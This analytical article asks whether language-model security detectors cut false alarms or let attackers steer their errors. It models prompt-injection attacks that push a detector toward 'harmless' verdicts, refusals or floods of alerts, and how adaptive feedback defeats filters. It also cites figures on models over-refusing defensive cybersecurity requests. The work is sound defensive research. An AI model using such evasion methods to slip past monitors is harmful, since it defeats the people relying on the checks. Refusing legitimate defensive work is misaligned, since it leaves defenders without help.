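# Whether language-model detectors reduce false positives or shift errors to where an attacker can influence them

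## What these detectors do and how their errors are counted

A language-model detector asks a large language model whether an item is malicious, vulnerable or harmless. The item may be a piece of source code, a web page, an email, a log entry or a prompt on its way to another model. Security teams have adopted these detectors mainly because their older ones raise too many false alarms. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, studied alarms about program bugs at the Chinese technology company Tencent. About 76% of the alarms in their sample were false, and staff spent 10 to 20 minutes checking each one. Analysts in security operations centres, who watch an organisation's networks and machines for intrusions, also get too many false alerts, and the time they spend on these makes them more likely to miss a real attack.

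### One alarm from start to finish

A static analyser is a program that examines source code without running it and reports operations that could go wrong. *VulnSAGE* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an alarm that one such tool, Infer, raised about the web server nginx. At the reported line, nginx copies the name of an error level, such as "notice", into a 2,048-byte block of memory. A name longer than the block would overwrite the memory next to it, a classic security flaw called a buffer overrun. Infer treats the length as any number from zero upwards instead of working out how long the names are, so it reports a possible overrun.

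The alarm is false because the names come from a fixed table inside the program, and the longest has six bytes. Anyone who could see the table and the size of the block would dismiss the alarm in seconds, but neither appears on the reported line, so software has to fetch them before a model can judge. VulnSAGE, the system that Chen and colleagues built, starts at the reported line and follows the program's dependencies from the length of the copy to the table that supplies it, and from the destination to the declaration that fixes its size. The model then interprets this code together with the analyser's report. Here the right answer is "false alarm", and the system then dismisses the report. If the table had contained a string of 3,000 bytes, the right answer would have been "real".

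Designs differ in how much they let the model decide. *ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which software fills in a fixed form with the code, the path that untrusted data takes to the reported line and a short list of rules for that kind of weakness. The label that the model returns is the verdict. VulnSAGE is stricter and accepts an interpretation only if program analysis confirms the relations in the code that it depends on. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026), the model writes a small program that sets up the relevant code for closer analysis, and the analyser, rather than the model, decides.

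A developer wastes a few minutes if the model upholds a false alarm, but if it dismisses a real defect, the program stays vulnerable and nobody learns of the mistake unless someone rechecks dismissed alarms.

### The only detector, or a filter behind another one

In the nginx case, the model is a second-stage filter that reviews an earlier detector's alarms and may clear them. The same arrangement exists outside source code. For instance, *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of 135 security alerts, some true and some false, to test whether models can sort them.

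A model can also be the only detector. *Clouding the Mirror* (Koide, Nakano and Chiba, 2026) examines systems that judge whether a website is phishing, meaning that it poses as a trusted brand to trick its visitors. The model gets the address, the page source and a screenshot, and no earlier tool has marked the page as suspect.

A filter cannot find an attack that the first detector missed, so adding one can lower the whole system's recall or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. A filter also receives a different mix of real and harmless cases than a model that works alone. In the Tencent sample, roughly one alarm in four was a real bug, because the analyser had already discarded most of the harmless code. A model that works alone has to process everything, and in most streams of web pages or log entries nearly everything is harmless.

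### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

A detector that must answer yes or no can flag a malicious item (a true positive), flag a harmless one (a false positive), pass a malicious one (a false negative, or miss) or pass a harmless one (a true negative). In program analysis "malicious" becomes "defective", and the rest carries over. Five quantities follow from these counts:

- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the detector flags: false positives divided by all harmless items.
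- The miss rate is the share of malicious items that it fails to flag: misses divided by all malicious items.
- Recall is one minus the miss rate, the share of malicious items that it does flag.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact malicious.
- The base rate is the share of all items that are malicious before any detector looks at them.

The first three measures describe how the detector treats items whose true class is known, while precision describes how often its alarms are correct. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) writes the false-positive rate as Pr(A | ¬I), the probability of an alarm A given that there is no intrusion I. Precision is Pr(I | A), the probability of an intrusion given an alarm. An analyst working through a queue of alerts experiences the detector's precision, but vendors and papers often advertise its false-positive rate.

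Many detectors produce a score instead of a yes or no, and their operators choose a decision threshold above which an item counts as malicious. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) choose thresholds that give their hostile-prompt detector low false-positive rates, then measure how many attacks it still catches. This is a fair way to compare two detectors. A language model that returns only a label has no threshold to adjust, so its operators can shift the balance between false positives and misses only indirectly, by rewording the request or changing the model.

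A fall in false positives therefore proves little without the miss rate. In an extreme case from the Tencent study, an older trained classifier called LineVul labeled every alarm false. This eliminated all the false positives but also dismissed every real bug, and LineVul still scored 76% for accuracy because 76% of the alarms were false.

### Why a low false-positive rate can still mean mostly false alarms

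Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the detector. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made this point about intrusion detection in 2000, with an illustration that *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) repeats. A disease affects one person in 10,000, and a test for it wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. Most people who test positive are healthy, because the healthy people wrongly flagged far outnumber everyone who is sick. Axelsson called overlooking this the base-rate fallacy.

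The table applies the same arithmetic to a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The detector examines one million items in each row, and only the number of attacks among them changes.

| Base rate | Attacks flagged | Harmless items flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
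| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

A test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless items corresponds to the top row, and a busy network may well resemble the bottom one. The detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.009%, roughly a hundred times lower, for even half of its alarms in the bottom row to be genuine. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, complains that two decades after Axelsson's paper the field still has no clear idea how low a "low" rate must be.

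In the 2022 work on malicious commands, the detector produced far more false positives in practice than its developers had expected. They advised against tuning these away, because that risks missing real attacks, and recommended that human analysts review the extra alerts. A second-stage filter uses a model to do part of that review.

### Numbers that resemble a false-positive rate

Papers on second-stage filters often report the share of false alarms that the filter removes. This share is useful, but it differs from the system's false-positive rate, which also depends on how many false alarms the analyser raised. Suppose an analyser examines 100,000 harmless functions and wrongly flags 1,000, a false-positive rate of 1%. A filter that clears 900 of those removes 90% of the false alarms and cuts the system's rate to 0.1%. If the analyser had wrongly flagged 10,000 functions, a filter that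 removed 90% of the false alarms would leave 1,000, a rate of 1%. The share removed also does not measure how many real defects the filter cleared by mistake.

Du and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of alarms that are false (one minus the analyser's precision), rather than the share of harmless items that are flagged. They use "false positive reduction recall" for the share of false alarms removed. *LLM-Driven SAST-Genius* (2025) reports a drop from 225 false positives to 20, a 91% reduction, but calculating the usual false-positive rate would also require the number of harmless items the analyser examined.

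A reported "recall" may not match its stated definition. Iranmanesh and colleagues define recall as the ability to detect real vulnerabilities and report 0.914 for GPT-5 on alarms from real projects. Their set contained 23 real vulnerabilities and 35 false alarms, and 0.914 is 32 out of 35. The figure therefore appears to be the share of false alarms that GPT-5 correctly cleared. If so, a high value is not evidence that the model missed few vulnerabilities.

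### When no answer comes back

Older classifiers return a score for nearly any input they can process, but a language model may refuse, answer in a form that the surrounding software cannot parse, or run out of time or space. Each of these is a "no verdict", a missing answer where the system expected a classification, and it can happen without an attacker. Iranmanesh and colleagues lost 14 calls to one small model because the code was too long for it, and 7 after they shortened the input. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,390 requests that student defenders put to models from 2024 during a cyber-defence competition. The models refused or deflected 12.2% of all the requests and 34.3% of those about malware analysis. Analysing an attack requires much the same words as planning one, which can cause refusals in detectors too, but the percentages do not transfer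 to a detector with a fixed question because these were requests for help in a chat.

When a detector gives no verdict, the effect on its error rates depends on how the system is set up to handle the item. Suppose a detector sees 100 malicious items, flags 80, passes 10 and gives no verdict on 10. If the system treats a missing verdict as an alarm, recall is 90%. If it lets those items through, recall is 80%. An evaluator who excludes them gets 89%, which doesn't describe any system that could be run. The same choice arises for harmless items, where treating a missing verdict as an alarm adds false positives. VulnSAGE can also answer "uncertain" when it finds too little support either way for a report. Unlike a failure to give a verdict, this answer is planned, so the designers can decide in advance who looks at the report next.

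### Prompt injection

The errors described so far are accidental, but an attacker can cause them deliberately through prompt injection, which means placing text in the data a model reads in order to change what the model does. Jacob and colleagues explain that this is possible because an application typically joins its own instructions and the outside data into one string. The model receives that string as a sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which it processes text. Some applications insert markers between the two parts, but the markers are also tokens in the same sequence.

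Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ended up running as a database command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because a model only predicts the next token from all the text before it and doesn't separate instructions from data. He writes that training and markers can make an attack harder, but that it may never be possible to rule one out.

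This weakness is a particular problem for detectors because they read material from people who may be hostile. Whoever builds a phishing site writes the page that the model will judge. A false description of the page's purpose may be enough to sway the verdict, even if the text gives the model no instructions. Koide and colleagues also distinguish attacks that aim for a "harmless" verdict from attacks that aim for a refusal or an unreadable answer. Studies report an attack success rate, which is the share of attacked items for which the attack achieves its intended outcome. To interpret that rate, readers need to know which outcome was intended. They also need to know whether the attack was fixed, meaning that the attacker wrote it once, or adaptive, meaning that the attacker revised it based on the detector's responses.

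### The two claims

Supporters claim that language-model detectors produce fewer false positives than older tools at the same miss rate. The miss rate must be the same for a fair comparison because any detector can reduce its false positives by flagging fewer items. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarising earlier work on static analysis, reports that combining an analyser with a model removes most false positives while keeping recall high. It also reports that general-purpose coding agents remove most false positives but may suppress real vulnerabilities.

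The competing claim is that these detectors replace accidental errors with errors that an attacker can choose. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people who work in security operations centres and found that their concern was shifting from false positives to attacks that staff would miss if they relied too much on a model. The interviewers had left prompt injection off their list of risks, but participants kept bringing it up. Prompt injection lets an outsider decide where a model's mistakes fall, which is a separate problem from over-reliance letting its ordinary mistakes through unchecked. Attackers evaded older detectors too, so the claim needs evidence that a model gives them more influence than they had before.

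Both claims can be true of the same system. A false-positive rate and a miss rate are averages over a collection of items, usually written by people who did not know that a model would read them. Whoever wrote the nginx table of error levels, for example, was not trying to deceive a reviewer. A filter could correctly clear nearly all such false alarms, lose very few real defects in ordinary code, and still clear the one dangerous item that was written to get past it.

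## What the arithmetic of errors predicts

A second-stage filter judges only the items that an earlier detector has flagged, so the rates of the two stages multiply. Suppose the first detector has recall t1 and false-positive rate f1, and the filter keeps a share t2 of the true alarms and a share f2 of the false ones and clears the rest. The whole system then has recall t1·t2 and false-positive rate f1·f2. Since t2 cannot exceed 1, the filter cannot raise recall, and every true alarm it clears lowers recall.

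Doctors use the same arithmetic when they confirm a positive screening test with a second test. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article on neglected tropical diseases, calculates the pair's sensitivity (the medical term for recall) by multiplying the sensitivities of the two tests. The pair's specificity (one minus the false-positive rate) can be higher than that of either test alone. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* calls the rule "believe the negative", because one negative result is enough to rule the disease out.

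The formulas hold only if t2 and f2 are measured on alarms that the first detector raises, because two tests often go wrong on the same cases. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when the results of two tests are positively dependent, the second is more sensitive among people who tested positive on the first. The tests can also share false positives. For example, a function that copies memory in an unusual but safe way may look dangerous to both a static analyser and a language model. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 5% of all harmless functions, but 30% of those that the analyser has already flagged. A team that measured the filter on general code would expect f2 to be 0.05 and would get six times as many false alarms as it planned for.

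### The filter on ordinary inputs

If 100 of 10,000 items are malicious, the first detector, with a recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.10, raises 95 true alarms and 990 false ones. The filter behind it keeps 90% of the true alarms (t2 = 0.90) and 5% of the false ones (f2 = 0.05), leaving about 86 true alarms and 50 false ones. The system's false-positive rate drops from 10% to 0.5% and its precision rises from 9% to 63%, but its miss rate almost triples, from 5% to 14.5%.

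In this illustrative example, the filter removes about 940 false alarms and between 9 and 10 real ones, or roughly 99 false alarms for each real one. If each false alarm takes 10 to 20 minutes to check, as at Tencent, the team saves between 17 and 33 hours of work for each real alarm it loses. That may be worthwhile when the alarms concern minor program bugs, but a terrible choice when they concern intrusions into a bank.

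The trade looks better when staff can't review every alarm. Suppose the team has time for only 300. Without the filter, it faces 1,085 alarms, and a random 300 would include about 26 of the 95 real attacks. With the filter, it faces 135 alarms and can review them all, including about 86 attacks. Staff therefore review more than three times as many attacks, even though the detectors' combined recall has fallen. A team that already reviews every alarm doesn't get this benefit.

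### A better detector or a moved threshold

A filter can remove most false alarms without being able to tell them from real ones. A program that kept 5% of the alarms at random would also leave about 50 false ones, but only 5 of the 95 real ones. The filter in the example does better because t2 is 18 times f2. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the odds that an alarm is real by this ratio, raising them from 95:990 to about 86:50. When alarms are kept at random, the ratio is 1, so the odds do not change.

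A more demanding comparison would raise the first detector's threshold until it also produced only 50 false alarms. If it still caught 90 attacks at that threshold, adding the filter would be worse than raising the threshold, and if it caught only 60, adding the filter would be better. An evaluation that compares the filtered system only with the first detector at its original threshold cannot distinguish the two cases.

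*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) compared two spam filters trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. Each filter gives every word a weight and flags a message if the weights of its words add up to more than a threshold. The naive Bayes filter sets each word's weight separately, based on how often the word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. The maximum-entropy filter adjusts all the weights together to separate the two kinds of mail as well as possible. When both thresholds were set to flag 10% of legitimate mail, the maximum-entropy filter missed 31% fewer spam messages. It was therefore the better detector on ordinary mail, and a change of threshold doesn't explain the difference.

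### Adding an attacker

Now let a share a of the malicious items carry an attack on the filter. Let s be the share of the filter's correct verdicts on those items that the attack reverses. Malicious items without an attack, a share 1 − a, still have recall t1·t2. For the others, recall falls to t1·t2·(1 − s). Adding the two groups in proportion gives the recall of the whole system:

t1 · t2 · (1 − a·s)

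The false-positive rate remains f1·f2 because the attacker does not change the harmless items. The formula assumes that the attack does not affect the first detector and that the attacked items would otherwise have been as easy to judge as the rest.

The table gives the formula's results for the same 10,000 items with s = 0.9, meaning that the attack reverses nine in ten correct verdicts wherever it appears.

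| System | Attacks caught | False alarms | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 95 | 990 | 10% | 9% |
| With filter, no malicious items attack it | 86 | 50 | 0.5% | 63% |
| With filter, 10% attack it | 78 | 50 | 0.5% | 61% |
| With filter, 50% attack it | 47 | 50 | 0.5% | 49% |
| With filter, all attack it | 9 | 50 | 0.5% | 15% |

In the last row the system misses 91 of the 100 malicious items, but its false-positive figure is as good as before. Staff who check the alarms could notice that precision has fallen, but they couldn't tell from the queue alone whether an attack had succeeded or fewer malicious items had arrived. If only 10 of the 10,000 items were malicious and nobody attacked the filter, the queue would also hold about 9 true alarms and 50 false ones.

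The team that can review only 300 alarms also loses the filter's benefit if the attack is common and effective enough. It reached about 26 attacks without the filter, and it reaches fewer with the filter once a·s exceeds about 0.69.

Published attack success rates may need converting before they can be used in this formula. Some studies count every attacked item that the model classified as harmless, including those it would have missed without the attack. If a model with t2 = 0.90 classifies 55% of attacked items as harmless, it still flags 45%, half of the 90% it flagged before the attack, so s is 0.5.

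*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) found the same pattern in spam filtering, which it modelled as a game between a classifier and an adversary who can alter malicious items but not innocent ones. Given 481 unaltered spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones, a naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages and wrongly flagged 2 of the legitimate ones. When a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each spam message, the filter missed all 481. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, it missed 408. The filter still flagged 2 legitimate messages in each test. In the formula, a was 1 in both tests, while s was 1 in the first and about 0.81 in the second.

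This spammer knew every weight in the filter, so the experiment gives a worst case rather than a typical spammer's success rate. Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that anticipated the alterations. Against added words it missed 93 spam messages, about as many as the original filter had missed without an attack, and it flagged no legitimate mail. They explain that a filter that expects spam to be disguised can accept some undisguised messages it would otherwise have flagged. The false-positive rate can therefore fall during an attack. Lowd and Meek objected that this defence assumed an attacker who knew everything about the original filter and nothing about the adjustment, and they doubted that real attackers would fit that assumption.

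### How many malicious items carry an attack

For accidental bugs, a is close to zero. A programmer who forgets to check the length of a copy has no reason to mislead a reviewer about a mistake that nobody has noticed. Comments near the bug may be wrong or out of date, but t2 already accounts for this, because a test on ordinary code includes such comments. The exception is a contributor who plants a defect on purpose and can write the surrounding text to hide it. Such contributors may be rare, but a defect that someone intends to exploit is likely to do more harm than an average one.

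Phishing is at the other extreme, since every phishing page has a hostile author who also controls what the detector reads. Once an attack on the detector works, its author can copy it to the next thousand pages with almost no effort, so the value of a can approach 1. Logs fall in between, because an intruder supplies some of their text and the organisation's own software writes the rest.

The value of a also depends on s. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, the adversary alters an item only if it expects to gain more from passing as innocent than it loses by making the change. A spammer, for example, will not change a message so much that it stops selling the product. Attacks therefore spread if they are easy and reliable, and stay rare if they seldom work. For the same reason, a can be zero on the day a detector goes into service and rise once attackers learn of it. Dalvi and colleagues stress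 that deploying a classifier itself changes the data. A collection of last year's phishing pages, written before anyone expected a language model to read them, can give a fair estimate of t2 but almost no information about a·s.

### Clearing, blocking and flooding

The formula covers an attacker who wants a false "harmless" verdict. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) calls this an integrity attack, because it lets hostile items through as normal. It also distinguishes attackers who need a specific intrusion to pass from those who are content if any intrusion does. The second kind has a much easier task, and an average can hide this difference. A filter that withstands 95% of attacks still lets through about 5 of every 100 attempts, which may be enough for an intruder who needs only one way into a network.

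An attacker may instead try to prevent the filter from giving a verdict. How much this helps the attacker depends on what the system does with unanswered items. Suppose all 95 true alarms in the example carry such an attack, and it prevents a verdict on 90% of them. If the system clears an alarm whenever the filter fails to answer, only about 9 attacks remain in the queue, the same result as with false "harmless" verdicts. If the system keeps the alarm, about 94 remain. The attacker is then worse off than without the attack, because the filter would have mistakenly cleared some of these alarms.

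But keeping unanswered alarms lets an attacker create work for the reviewers. Barreno and colleagues define an availability attack as one that causes so many errors, both false positives and misses, that the system becomes effectively unusable. Administrators may then switch the detector off, letting any intrusion through. This attacker is trying to exhaust the reviewers and can manipulate harmless items too. Suppose an outsider sends 2,000 extra harmless items to the system in the example, written so that half of them remain alarms after both stages. The queue grows from 135 alarms to 1,135. A team that can review 300 of them at random now reaches about 23 real attacks, slightly fewer than before it had a filter. The false-positive rate rises from 0.5% to nearly 9%, so the team will notice that something is wrong, even if it cannot immediately tell which alarms to ignore.

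Attackers could induce false alarms before language models existed. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) discusses an experiment in which hostile messages in a spam filter's training data raised its false-positive rate by biasing it towards calling mail spam. Barreno and colleagues classify attacks on training data as "causative" and attacks that leave training alone as "exploratory". Prompt injection against a trained model is exploratory in this scheme, but only loosely. They had in mind an adversary who probes a classifier to find its existing errors, while hostile text in a prompt can also change the task the model carries out.

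### Older detectors under attack

Attackers can deceive older detectors too, so a high value of s does not by itself show that language-model detectors are worse than what they replace. A 2019 dispute about the antivirus product CylancePROTECT shows how to compare them. The product used a neural network to classify programs as malicious or harmless, whereas older products relied on signatures, which are fixed patterns that identify known malicious files. In July 2019 the security company Skylight Cyber announced that it could alter malicious programs so that Cylance accepted them. Its *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) reports a test on 384 malicious files, in which the product judged 88.54% harmless after the alteration.

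CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives lower success rates, a reported figure of about 85% and 50% from Cylance's internal tests, and adds that an attacker would need little effort either way. BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, denied that the bypass was universal and said it got around one of the product's components in certain circumstances.

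Even the highest of these figures is incomplete without the corresponding figure for signatures. Skylight Cyber conceded that finding a bias in a learned model is harder than evading a simple signature. Before its main test, it changed a single byte in a well-known password-stealing tool. Cylance still recognised the tool, which Skylight Cyber claimed put the product ahead of more than half of its competitors. On that evidence, a buyer who went back to signatures alone would have gained little protection against an attacker willing to edit files.

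Cylance's model had a different weakness. Skylight Cyber had bypassed many other antivirus products, but each bypass was specific to one file and took time and expertise. Against Cylance, one alteration worked on nearly any malicious program. The first success took a lot of effort and the later ones took almost none, which is the situation in which a rises towards 1. A fair comparison should therefore measure the effort each further evasion takes as well as the success rate. A general-purpose language model that many organisations use as a detector could have the same weakness, if one piece of hostile text works on many items and in many places.

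Results on ordinary inputs do not predict how this comparison will turn out. In the Hotmail experiment, the maximum-entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek then simulated a spammer who could get feedback from each filter. Of their two attacks using this feedback, the one that needed fewer queries cut the amount of spam blocked by 63% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for the maximum-entropy filter. This was probably because the maximum-entropy filter gave very large weights to more words than naive Bayes did. A spammer who found the heavily weighted words typical of legitimate mail needed only a few of them to disguise a message. After Lowd and Meek retrained both filters on examples of the attack, each blocked about as much spam as it had originally. But they tested the retrained filters on attack lists the filters had already learned from, so the result does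 not show how well either would handle a new list.

Whether a language model improves on the older detector it replaces depends on which catches more attacks at the same false-positive rate when attackers adapt to each. Either could catch more. For example, if an older detector has a recall of 0.95 but under attack misses 80% of the malicious items it would otherwise catch, it would catch 19% of them. A language model with a recall of 0.90 that misses 50% of those it would otherwise catch would still catch 45%.

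A second-stage filter cannot catch more attacks than the unfiltered detector. Anything that evades the first detector never reaches the filter, and the attacker gets a second chance with whatever is flagged. A fairer comparison is with the first detector alone, its threshold raised to produce the same number of false alarms. Raising the threshold can also help an attacker. When Lowd and Meek tightened their spam filters from a false-positive rate of 10% to 5%, the filters became more vulnerable. A higher threshold leaves more malicious items close to the boundary, where a small change is enough to evade detection. Reducing false positives can therefore make evasion easier with or without a language model, and only testing both options under attack can show which makes it easier.

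### Why a failed attack proves little

The value of s depends on the attack as well as the detector. An attacker with several attacks to choose from will use the one that works best, so the s that matters for security is the highest one they can achieve. A fixed attack that fails shows only that one text, written without knowledge of the detector's outputs, did not work, so it sets no upper limit on that value. A fixed attack that succeeds does set a lower limit, because an adaptive attacker could use it too.

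Lowd and Meek counted how many added words a spammer would need to get half of the blocked spam past two filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy. Words picked at random from a dictionary made messages look more like spam, so an evaluator who tested only random words would have declared both filters safe. With better guesses but still no feedback, the simulated spammer needed 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. When the spammer could send test messages and see the results, the numbers fell to 29 and 9.

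Repeated attempts alone can greatly increase an attacker's chance of success. If each revision of a text has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. Real revisions are not independent, since several versions of a bad idea may all fail for the same reason, but an attacker who sees the responses can drop the bad idea and build on a better one. Inconsistent answers from the detector offer limited protection. Lowd and Meek considered a filter that deliberately misclassifies some messages, and concluded that an attacker could average out the noise by sending more tests, while users would suffer the extra errors.

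The Cylance case shows how a reassuring test result can mislead. BlackBerry added checks against tampering, made the model less sensitive to features that carried too much weight and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It then asked SE Labs, an independent testing company, to test the new version. BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reports that SE Labs used Skylight Cyber's techniques and some additional ones, and that the product caught every altered file. This is good evidence that the repair stopped the published attack and close variants of it. BlackBerry does not report that the testers kept revising their files in response to the product's verdicts. Before that test, the CERT Coordination Center had also expected the patch to stop the known attack, but judged that the remaining features would "almost certainly" leave enough room for others.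 It advised developers to keep signatures and rules alongside the model.

An adaptive attack needs feedback, and attackers differ in how much they can get. Someone who submits code to a company's private review system may never learn the result. Lowd and Meek point out that test messages also cost money. A spammer who wants to reach 10 million mailboxes can afford 100,000 of them, while even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. But attackers don't always have to experiment on the victim's system. Barreno and colleagues warned that anyone with access to a publicly available classifier can test an intrusion on it first, then use it wherever the same classifier is running. Skylight Cyber chose Cylance partly because it could obtain the product. An attacker who knows which commercial language model a detector uses can practise on that model privately, though the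 detector's instructions and surrounding software may still make the detector respond differently.

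## Tests on static-analysis alarms

Static analysis is convenient for measuring how many real and false alarms a second-stage filter keeps. It produces many alarms, each one points to a particular line, and a programmer can usually tell whether an alarm is correct by reading the code.

The Tencent study, published in January 2026, is especially informative because its alarms came from routine checks of a working business's code. Du and colleagues collected 433 alarms that BkCheck, Tencent's own static analyser, raised about the company's advertising software between September 2024 and June 2025. Of these, 105 were real bugs and 328 were false alarms. The sample contains 136 alarms about null-pointer dereferences (following a reference that points to nothing), 139 about out-of-bounds access (reading or writing past the end of a block of memory) and 158 about division by zero.

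BkCheck scans every change to the code. A developer judges each alarm, and a second person rechecks those the developer called false. Du and colleagues took their labels from the records of this process and checked them again. They dropped duplicates and any alarms that concerned abandoned code, lacked the surrounding code or had not been settled by the reviewers.

The researchers then gave the alarms to four models: GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Qwen-3-Coder and DeepSeek-R1. All four date from 2024 or 2025, so newer models may do better. Because a model can give different answers to the same question, the researchers asked each question three times and took the majority verdict.

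### Plain prompts and hybrids

The simplest method is to ask the model in a plain prompt whether the alarm is real. Du and colleagues compared this with two hybrids that combine a model with static analysis. One of them, LLM4SA, gives the model the analyser's report and a large amount of surrounding code, including the functions that call the reported one and those it calls. The model reads all of this at once and decides whether the alarm is real.

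LLM4PFA checks whether the program can ever reach the reported error. Suppose an analyser warns of a division by zero because a function divides a total by the number of items in a list, which could be empty. If the program reaches that line only after checking that the list isn't empty, the conditions for the error contradict each other and the alarm is false. LLM4PFA uses static analysis to extract such conditions, called path constraints, along the route from the origin of a value to the reported line, and the model works out from the surrounding code whether they can all hold at once.

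The table converts the published rates into counts. Since the rates have only two decimal places, a count may be off by one or two.

| Model | Plain prompt | LLM4SA | LLM4PFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 148 false alarms removed, 36 real bugs lost | 276 removed, 17 lost | 321 removed, 26 lost |
| Claude Opus 4 | 85 removed, 18 lost | 292 removed, 29 lost | 308 removed, 13 lost |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 171 removed, 40 lost | 315 removed, 37 lost | 321 removed, 22 lost |
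| DeepSeek-R1 | 95 removed, 17 lost | 302 removed, 15 lost | 312 removed, 15 lost |

With a plain prompt, the models could barely tell real alarms from false ones. Claude Opus 4 kept 83% of the real alarms and 74% of the false ones, which raised the share of real alarms from 24% to 26%. It removed 85 false alarms and about 18 real ones, while deleting alarms at random until 85 false ones were gone would have removed about 27 real ones.

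ReGVD, an older classifier trained on labelled examples of vulnerable code, did about as well. It removed about 62 false alarms and lost about 14 real bugs, although nobody had retrained it on Tencent's code. With a plain prompt, Claude's accuracy was 0.40, while Devign, another older classifier, reached 0.44. Du and colleagues' claim that every language-model method consistently outperformed the older classifiers is therefore hard to defend for plain prompts.

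Better prompts helped somewhat. When the prompt included worked examples of real and false alarms, Claude removed about 236 false alarms but lost about 27 real bugs. When the prompt described the bug type, Claude removed about 197 false alarms and lost about 14 real bugs. Du and colleagues judged a third technique, telling the model to reason step by step, to be the weakest. Yet with that prompt Claude lost only about 6 real bugs, the fewest in the study, while removing about 82 false alarms. Claude's accuracy with this prompt was low because most of the alarms are false, which is also why LineVul's accuracy was high.

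The hybrids made a much larger difference. With LLM4PFA, Claude left about 92 real alarms and 20 false ones in the queue. The same model had barely beaten chance with a plain prompt, and only the evidence it was given and how it had to work through that evidence had changed. *VulnSAGE*, which dismissed the false alarm about nginx, uses the same idea. So does an earlier filter, described in *Utilizing Precise and Complete Code Context to Guide LLM* (2024), that cuts the program down to the lines relevant to each warning.

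### What "high recall" means in bugs

Du and colleagues describe LLM4PFA as eliminating 94–98% of false positives while maintaining high recall. Recall ranged from 0.75 with GPT-4o to 0.88 with Claude. With Claude, LLM4PFA removed 94% of the false positives and lost 13 real bugs. With GPT-4o and Qwen-3-Coder, it removed 98% but lost 26 and 22 real bugs, respectively.

A team that switched from Claude to GPT-4o would eliminate 13 more false alarms but miss 13 more real bugs. At 10 to 20 minutes per alarm, it would save between two and four and a half hours of checking. That is a poor trade for almost any team, and describing the results as "high recall" obscures it.

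Elsewhere in the paper, Du and colleagues are more careful, writing that recall remains below the 90% that companies expect and that some manual review is still necessary. They suggest that the model could replace one of the two rounds of human review. How safe this is depends on which round it replaces. If the model takes over the developer's first look and a reviewer still checks every alarm it clears, the reviewer could still catch the 13 real bugs it missed. But those bugs would be among about 321 cleared alarms, and a reviewer who finds the model right 24 times out of 25 may stop looking closely.

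The savings are still large. Checking 308 false alarms by hand takes 51 to 103 hours. LLM4PFA with Claude took about 17 seconds and cost about 12 cents per alarm. Du and colleagues add that the model's written explanations cut the time a person needs to check an alarm from about 10 minutes to about 3, even when an explanation contains mistakes.

Several features of the sample probably make the filter look better than it would in daily use. Null-pointer alarms made up about 52% of the warnings in Tencent's records but only 31% of the sample, while division-by-zero alarms made up about 10% of the records and 36% of the sample. Almost every method did best on division by zero, and null pointers were the hardest of the three types, so the sample contains too many easy alarms and too few hard ones. Du and colleagues also concede that most of the warnings involved only short pieces of code. The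 functions on which every method failed were on average about 96 lines longer than usual and had 21 more conditional statements.

The real queue also contains a higher share of false alarms than the sample. Du and colleagues put that share above 90% when they count the records they had to discard. If it were exactly 90%, and LLM4PFA with Claude kept the same rates as in the sample, about 62% of the alarms left in the queue would be real, compared with 83% in the sample.

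A loss of 13 out of 105 real bugs is compatible with a true loss rate anywhere from about 7% to 20%, so the difference between Claude's 13 and DeepSeek's 15 is not meaningful. The Tencent study is also not an independent test of LLM4PFA, since Xueying Du is the lead author of both that study and the earlier paper that introduced the tool. The earlier paper, *Minimizing False Positives in Static Bug Detection via LLM-Enhanced Path Feasibility Analysis* (Du, 2025), reported that LLM4PFA removed 72% to 96% of false positives and missed 3 of 45 real bugs. On Tencent's code, the share of real bugs lost was about two to four times as high.

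### Public benchmarks and real projects

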